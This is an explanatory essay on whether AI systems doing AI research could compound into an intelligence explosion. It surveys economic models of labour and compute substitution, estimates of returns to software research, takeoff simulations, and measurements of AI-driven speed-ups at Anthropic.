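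Some forecasters use the last row. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, mainly because this assumption is plausible and keeps the model simple. The middle rows give fairly similar results for a 10-fold rise in labour, but the exact value of σ matters much more for forecasts in which AI labour grows a thousandfold or a millionfold.

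L also has to include all research work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI makes only the coding 10 times faster, labour grows by a factor of the square root of 10, about 3.2, in the simplest of Kwa's models. By Greenblatt's formula, research output is then only 1.9 times as high.

### What labs' spending suggests about σ

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ for AI labs. It uses staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

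Their method uses the fact that compute became much cheaper over those years, while researchers did not. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more of whatever has become cheaper, and σ determines how much more:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, a lab will use ten times as much compute per employee, so the split of its spending stays the same. If it uses more than ten times as much, it is replacing labour with compute, and σ is above 1.

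In the data, compute per employee rose so steeply that Whitfill and Wu's first model gives a σ of 2.58. With equal weights, ten times the labour would then multiply output by 4.6, and adding more labour could raise output without limit.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. Although compute got cheaper, training runs grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

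The second estimate is weak because it uses assumed figures for research compute, a limitation that Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no yearly figures, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, so the data can't show how labs changed it in response to prices.

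The first estimate has problems too. If that model were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not change the result, but it changes it completely. The estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu regard these results as similar to the main one, but a value of 0.89 would limit output, though only at roughly 300 times today's level. The study therefore leaves open whether σ is above or below 1.

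Other industries offer more data but are less like AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit AI labs to about six times their present pace. Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize when the mix of labour and capital changes.

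Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because it finds it implausible that research speed would be capped below ten times today's pace. It based this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. No measurement has settled the value of σ yet, so the lower rows of the table remain possible.

### Getting more from the same chips

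The formula holds compute fixed, but researchers with more time can learn more from each hour of chip use, for example by running smaller experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments are not the only ones that count. It says that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that progress does not depend entirely on the number of near-frontier experiments, though labs also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have made up for the shortage.

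Small experiments can miss methods that help only at large scale, but Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this does not significantly slow progress.

Researchers can also choose their experiments better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of a speedrun contest in which people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. If a lab tests 100 ideas and ten help, a researcher with better judgement who picks 100 ideas of which 20 help doubles the gain without using more chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a lab's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These guesses suggest that better judgement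 could be worth more than having ten times as much labour of today's quality.

Faster code frees compute. If AI systems make a lab's experiments run twice as fast, K doubles. With ten times the labour, doubling K raises output from 3.5 to 4.8 times its original level by Greenblatt's formula, and from 1.8 to 3.3 times if σ is 0.5. The gain is largest where compute is the tighter constraint. However, well-tuned code has limited room to get faster.

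### Faster researchers or more of them

Ten times the labour could mean ten times as many researchers or the same number thinking ten times as fast. These are equal in the formula only if the extra researchers never repeat each other's work. With the harsh exponent of 0.4 from the discussion of *Slow corporations*, ten times as many researchers count as only 2.5 times the labour.

| What the lab gains | Output by Greenblatt's formula | Output if σ is 0.5 |
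|---|---|---|
| Researchers who think 10 times as fast | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 times as many researchers | 1.7 | 1.4 |

By this exponent, matching a 10-fold gain in speed would take about 316 times as many researchers. A fast researcher can read the result of one test before planning the next, whereas researchers working in parallel have to choose their tests before they know what the others have found.

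In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks that even a fixed exponent is too optimistic for very large numbers of researchers, because it implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because each improvement needs several rounds of design and testing. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work.

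AI systems have some advantages in coordinating research, since a new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and results without any training. But they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, after which further gains would need their own research. Labs could measure when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups the same problem for a fixed time.

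Faster thinking doesn't remove the wait for experiments to finish either. Each step of a training run depends on the result of the previous step, so extra chips can shorten a run only up to a point, though they let a lab run more experiments at once.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make far less progress should also expect a lab with many fast AI researchers to make far more.

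This inference works well if σ is near 1. By Greenblatt's formula, a tenth of the labour then cuts output by a factor of 3.5, and ten times the labour raises it by the same factor. If σ is 0.5, however, a lab can lose much of its output when it is short of researchers yet gain little from extra ones. A tenth of the labour cuts output by a factor of 5.5, while ten times the labour raises it only 1.8 times.

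### The supply of chips

Kwa estimates that labs' compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's exponents multiplies research output by about 1.6. He calculates that if compute grew 8-fold over two years while AI raised labour 3.5-fold, progress would be 5.1 times as fast. AI labour would account for only a factor of 2, and the added compute for the rest.

Chip supply responds slowly to a sudden rise in demand. Making an advanced chip takes months and building a chip factory takes years, so next year's supply depends mostly on decisions companies have already made. If software research sped up 3.5 times, a normal year of software progress would take less than three and a half months. In that time compute would grow by about 36%, instead of tripling as it does in a normal year. Researchers would therefore have much less new compute for each unit of progress.

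A lab can respond sooner by moving chips from serving customers to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a lab a strong incentive to do this. Tadepalli also argues that, after allowing for this, AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck would be hard to detect this early. Doubling labour raises output about 1.5 times by Greenblatt's formula and 1.3 times if σ is 0.5, and present measurements are not precise enough to distinguish the two.

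### Automating tasks and making progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people too readily equate automating tasks with faster progress. In September 2026, he pointed to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are, and the companies still need engineers. He expects the same in AI research. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but the work between those tasks is hard to specify and will still need people.

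Narayanan also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown if researchers who use similar models end up with similar ideas. He regards the need for human involvement as an advantage because it gives people regular chances to check what AI systems are doing.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the harder parts of research. Agents received the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day, often after testing them on poor data. They also left more than half of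 their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of resources was not the main problem. The sample was very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

People may still be needed as agents improve. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could then become very fast while people remained central to it.

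The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to be easier to automate than Narayanan does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks persistent trial and error will be even more valuable to AI labs than to mathematicians, because the labs mostly want methods that work, while mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true.

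One of Patel's critics had argued that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Another objection was that AI is still worse than people at most jobs. Patel answered that it needs to excel only at AI research, because improvements there tend to spread. The transformer, for instance, began as a method for translation. He expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

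Critics also say that progress depends on data, which AI researchers can't produce by thinking. Patel cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. But most of the data improvement came from filtering text and generating new examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

These answers make a fairly strong case that AI could take over much of the labour in AI research. They make a weaker case that this labour would be enough, because even a good measure is useful only once someone has trained a model to measure. Patel's own study of data needed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, perhaps as much as $100,000, to answer one question.

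## How speed-ups could compound into years of progress per calendar year

When AI systems do AI research, a better system is also a better researcher, so each improvement can bring the next one sooner. Whether progress then accelerates or slows depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and published estimates support both outcomes. A simulation by the research group Forethought gives about a 60% chance that, once AI does all the research, more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

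### A series that adds up to four years

Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he and several later computer scientists modelled it with sets of differential equations. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version that needs only arithmetic. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years that researchers spend improving them, and the researchers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

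2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After four years, the speed would be infinite. Few people take the infinity literally, but the series shows how progress that is steady per year of thought can become explosive per calendar year.

The argument assumes that every doubling of computer speed takes the same two years of thought. If each doubling needed twice as much thought as the last, every doubling would still take two calendar years, even with faster thinking. The argument also assumes that computers can get faster without limit and that faster thinking speeds up every part of the research.

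The last assumption matters a lot. Suppose building and testing the new machine takes three months of each doubling, and faster thinking can't shorten that time. The first doubling still takes 24 months, but the next three take 13.5, 8.25 and 5.6 months. After four years, the machines are 8 times faster instead of infinitely fast. The pace then approaches one doubling every three months, which is still a 16-fold gain each year.

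*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, in general, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. If every generation took six months and improved on the last by 2 times, then 4, then 16, then 256, and so on, capability would grow faster than any exponential but still be finite on every date. According to the paper, a period of growth on course to reach infinity by a fixed date will probably end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

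### When the loop speeds up

Recent models usually hold the hardware fixed and let AI improve only the software. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling takes more work.

The balance between the two depends on the returns to software research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time researchers have done as much work again as in all the years before. Each doubling then takes twice as much work as the last, and twice as many AI researchers finish it in the same time. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the workforce has doubled, so

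time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Yudkowsky's series, in which each step takes half as long as the one before, is the case where r is infinitely large.

This formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers repeat each other's work and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, allows for this by multiplying the exponent by p, the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median value for p is 0.3. The table shows the results with and without this correction if the first doubling takes one month.

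| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Relative length with p = 0.3 | Time for ten doublings with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | 1.09 | 15 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 0.97 | 8.6 months |

With p at 0.3, r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the change is gradual. At an r of 1.2, efficiency has to double 20 times, a million-fold gain, before the pace of progress doubles. At an r of 2.5, it takes between five and six doublings. An r only slightly above 1 therefore doesn't produce what most people would call an explosion.

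### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects evidence on efficiency from several fields. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Rougher studies of translation and the game of Go found halvings every four to six months. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for language models. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1.

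They also cite a less encouraging study of algorithms of all kinds. It found that nearly half of algorithm families had hardly improved on large problems in several decades, so software does not always keep getting better.

For language models, the estimate of r depends mostly on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT. At that rate, r is about 0.8 if efficiency doubles each year, which is the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is about 1.3 if efficiency triples, and about 2.7 if efficiency grows 10-fold, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

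Tadepalli also compares published estimates of r, including one from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and two by Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
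| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. The estimates are not independent, since several draw on the same data.

Such estimates can involve a lot of judgement. To reach 1.2, Davidson and Houlden started from the best data they could find, which was on computer vision, and adjusted it five times.

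| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The size of the largest computers stops growing | 1.7 |
| Software gets harder to improve before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

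The first adjustment alone doubles r, an estimate based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, but with the other adjustments, r is about 0.6 and progress slows down. An appendix to the paper excludes gains in capability and still puts r between 1 and 2, but it omits the adjustments for fixed compute and fixed hardware, which would bring the whole range below 1. So the case for acceleration depends heavily on counting greater capability as equivalent to many extra copies.

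### Simulating a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally skilled and think 30 times faster. Research labour rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed. The company never pauses to let people catch up or check that the new systems are safe.

Three inputs largely determine the results. One is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over. Davidson and Houlden compared several ways of estimating this:

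- In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to a 10-fold speed-up when asked for a total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of gain separately.
- Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute implied 21-fold.
- A production function with equal exponents for labour and compute gave 15-fold. In this calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, while making them think 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5 times.

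They chose a lower range, 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. The other two inputs are r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limits of software, which they set at the 6 to 16 years of progress described earlier.

The simulation, a few lines of code, assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any gain as useful as having twice as many copies. With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. At each step the program doubles the software, adds the time this took to the total, and calculates the length of the next doubling from r and p. It also lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times, drawing each input at random from its range.

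They assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress. The table gives their results. Its last column shows what their range for the initial speed-up would imply if the pace stayed constant.

| Progress | Calendar time | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial pace never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
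| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop makes almost no difference to these chances, because progress accelerates in some runs and slows in others, and these effects roughly cancel out. The paper's best-known results therefore come mainly from the jump in research labour when AI takes over research, and hardly at all from compounding. Compounding matters much more over short periods. Without it, ten years of progress in four months would be impossible within these ranges.

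Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. In one, companies must retrain their models from scratch, so they use some of each software gain to shorten training runs. This barely changed the results. In the other, AI takes over AI research gradually over five years. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

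They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than today and might be more than 10 times faster. They rule out 30 times faster unless a radically new approach to AI appears. These estimates are cautious in that they assume a fixed supply of compute, while companies would probably keep buying chips. But a company that stopped to test its systems would make slower progress than the simulation assumes.

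### Are the inputs too crude?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the simulation and equations make it look far better founded than it is. As an example, the reader cited the guess that better learning rules could improve on the brain's by 3 to 30 times, and said the paper didn't explain why the upper figure should not be 300, or 3 million. Another commenter added that elaborate calculation can't make a result more reliable if the result depends almost entirely on a guess about the limits of software.

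Davidson replied that the model is very simple and that most of the paper's length goes into estimating its inputs. He agreed that the limits were especially uncertain and that a wider range, with more chance of a dramatic explosion, would be reasonable. But he thought dropping the simulation would make the forecast worse, because readers could no longer see how the assumptions led to the conclusions or try their own assumptions. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's claim to show how big the explosion would be.

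In another exchange, Davidson tested how much the guess matters by raising the upper limit on improvements beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The objection that the limit is a guess therefore weakens the extreme results much more than the moderate ones. But it applies equally to the initial speed-up, which the moderate results depend on and which comes partly from the guesses of five people.

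Davidson also acknowledged that the model ignores where new training data would come from, and called this one of its biggest weaknesses. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) later concluded that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts a faster explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*, which supplies its numbers, estimates how long people working without AI would need to get from one stage of AI to the next, then divides that time by a multiplier for each stage. For example, if a step would take people ten years and the multiplier averages 25, the step takes about five months.

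These multipliers cover only software, so the last column of the table converts them to overall progress, assuming that software normally provides half of progress and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

| Stage | Software multiplier | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, which matches the best human coders | 5 | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers | 25 | 13 |
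| Superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human researcher | 250 | about 125 |
| Artificial superintelligence, which is far better than people at all mental work | 2,000 | about 1,000 |

At a multiplier of 250, a normal year of software progress takes about a day and a half. At 2,000, it takes less than five hours. Each stage of the scenario is brief, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the yearly averages in Davidson and Houlden's results. They roughly estimate a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

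The multipliers are no more certain than the other inputs. Davidson and Houlden report that one AI 2027 calculation produced a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher by combining gains such as smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute. That is 17 times the multiplier in the table.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, later published another model. According to Tadepalli, it uses the same standard growth model as Forethought's two papers. The newer forecasts therefore depend much more directly on how quickly software gets harder to improve.

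### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

These growth models all assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli rejects that assumption, so his October 2026 model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

In this model, greater efficiency alone can raise research output only so far, because some tasks still require people. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one research task can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most about 6-fold, even with unlimited copies. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability also has to come with greater efficiency, because otherwise AI must spread the same computing power over more tasks.

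Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the growth in research staff to get the 1.07 in the earlier table. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software. The resulting r for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

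Both conditions held, producing an explosion, in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which used inputs chosen to span the published evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, but it still shows how evenly balanced the evidence is. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of runs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest, compared with 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

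The estimate for capability is probably too high. METR's tasks are better specified than much real research, so a longer horizon on them may automate less of a researcher's job than the model assumes. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. Even so, it shows that the most useful thing to measure is how fast efficiency is growing at the leading labs. Knowing that would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

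### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the loop as it works now, while people still do part of the research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The loop would therefore have to be about 1.7 times as strong for progress to accelerate on its own, though they think it is getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

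The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so his larger gap presumably comes from different data. He argues that OpenAI's own figures show how weak the loop is, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. He also says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data is needed.

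Naam also argues, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that OpenAI's data shows AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Naam expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress to require exponentially more compute and money. In September, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Smith reports some support from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that each unit of progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but also that progress had accelerated.

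Naam's last point has weakened since September. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's test scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. But the pace of progress alone doesn't prove whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, but the effect may be too small to notice at first. If it is below 1, the effects of an improvement die away, but progress can still be rapid for other reasons, such as more chips.

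If Patel is right that AI will soon transform AI research as it did mathematics, the strength of today's loop is weak evidence of how strong it will be once AI matches the best researchers. In Tadepalli's model, too, the loop can strengthen sharply as AI takes over the last tasks that need people. This answers Naam's evidence about short tasks well, but it doesn't answer his argument about diminishing returns, because improvements will keep getting harder to find after AI takes over the research. Whether AI can outpace that growing difficulty depends on r.

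A loop that can't sustain itself may still add a lot to progress. If every improvement led to another one 0.6 times as large, roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%, the total gain would be 2.5 times the original. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, the total would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times the original.

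## What has been measured inside AI companies

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic probably improved its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear answers. How much of this speed-up came from AI doing research is disputed, with estimates from under half to about 80%. Trials on single tasks, counts of code and surveys of staff help to judge those estimates, though each has different biases.

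### Timing programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Kwa attributes part of this misjudgement to inexperience with AI tools.

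METR began a second trial later that year with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

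To see why this lowers the result, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and doesn't help with the others. The total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, so the programmer works 1.6 times as fast. But if the programmer holds back the five tasks where AI helps, the trial shows no speed-up. Losing the people who benefit most from AI has a similar effect, so such a trial becomes less informative as AI becomes more useful.

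METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoids this problem because everyone in it had an AI model to work with. However, its 1.8-fold speed-up is only the gain from one model to a later one, on a single task with a clear measure of success.

Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on people's own judgement. METR (2026) reported in May that people who used AI tools gave median estimates of a 3-fold gain in speed and a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Speed tends to overstate value because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, making a chart in ten minutes instead of thirty adds little value if nobody needed the chart. When asked about particular dates, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a 2-fold gain for March 2026. The March 2025 estimate is for about the time when METR's trial found that AI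 slowed programmers down, though the two studies covered different people.

### Eight times as much code

Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its programs, according to Tom's Hardware. The amount of code added per contributor was 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic cautions that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware adds that the figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

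In July 2026, Kwa calculated what an 8-fold rise in code would mean for research if the new code were as useful as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In his simplest model,

labour speed-up = (growth in code)^0.5 × (growth in other work)^0.5,

so 8 times the code and no more of anything else gives a labour speed-up of 2.8.

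The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other work once coding becomes quick. An 8-fold rise in code output then requires AI to have made coding far more than 8 times faster, which also frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same rise. Kwa's figures show that the two effects almost cancel out.

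| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The weaker assumption is that new code is as useful as old code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers who could be compared wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central value of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, output has really risen about 4.4-fold and the labour speed-up is only 1.8 to 2.1.

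Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR generate programs they would never write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Researchers may spend more time on code than is useful because writing it with AI is fun.

But AI also helps with reading, writing and planning. If it made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simplest estimate of the speed-up would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 from coding alone, though some of his colleagues disagree. A labour speed-up of 2.5 makes software research about 1.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula for combining labour with experiment compute.

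### Staff who say they are four times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, in which the median employee reported getting four times as much done with AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets this claim strictly. On his interpretation, Anthropic would do equally well if it had no AI but its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely, and wrote that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if he came to believe it.

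Kwa's model supports his doubts. In the model, producing 8 times as much code gives a speed-up of only 2.8, so the rest of a researcher's work would also have to go twice as fast for the speed-up to reach 4. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described the gains as mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. It also put the effect of AI well short of doubling overall progress. Even a true 4-fold labour speed-up would be compatible with that estimate. By Greenblatt's formula, it would make software research 2.1 times as fast, and if software normally provides half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast.

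METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's own research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Programmers in METR's first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their 4-fold speed-up would really be about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. Anthropic's staff have much more experience with the tools, so their error may be smaller.

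### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time workers carried out the assessment for METR between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

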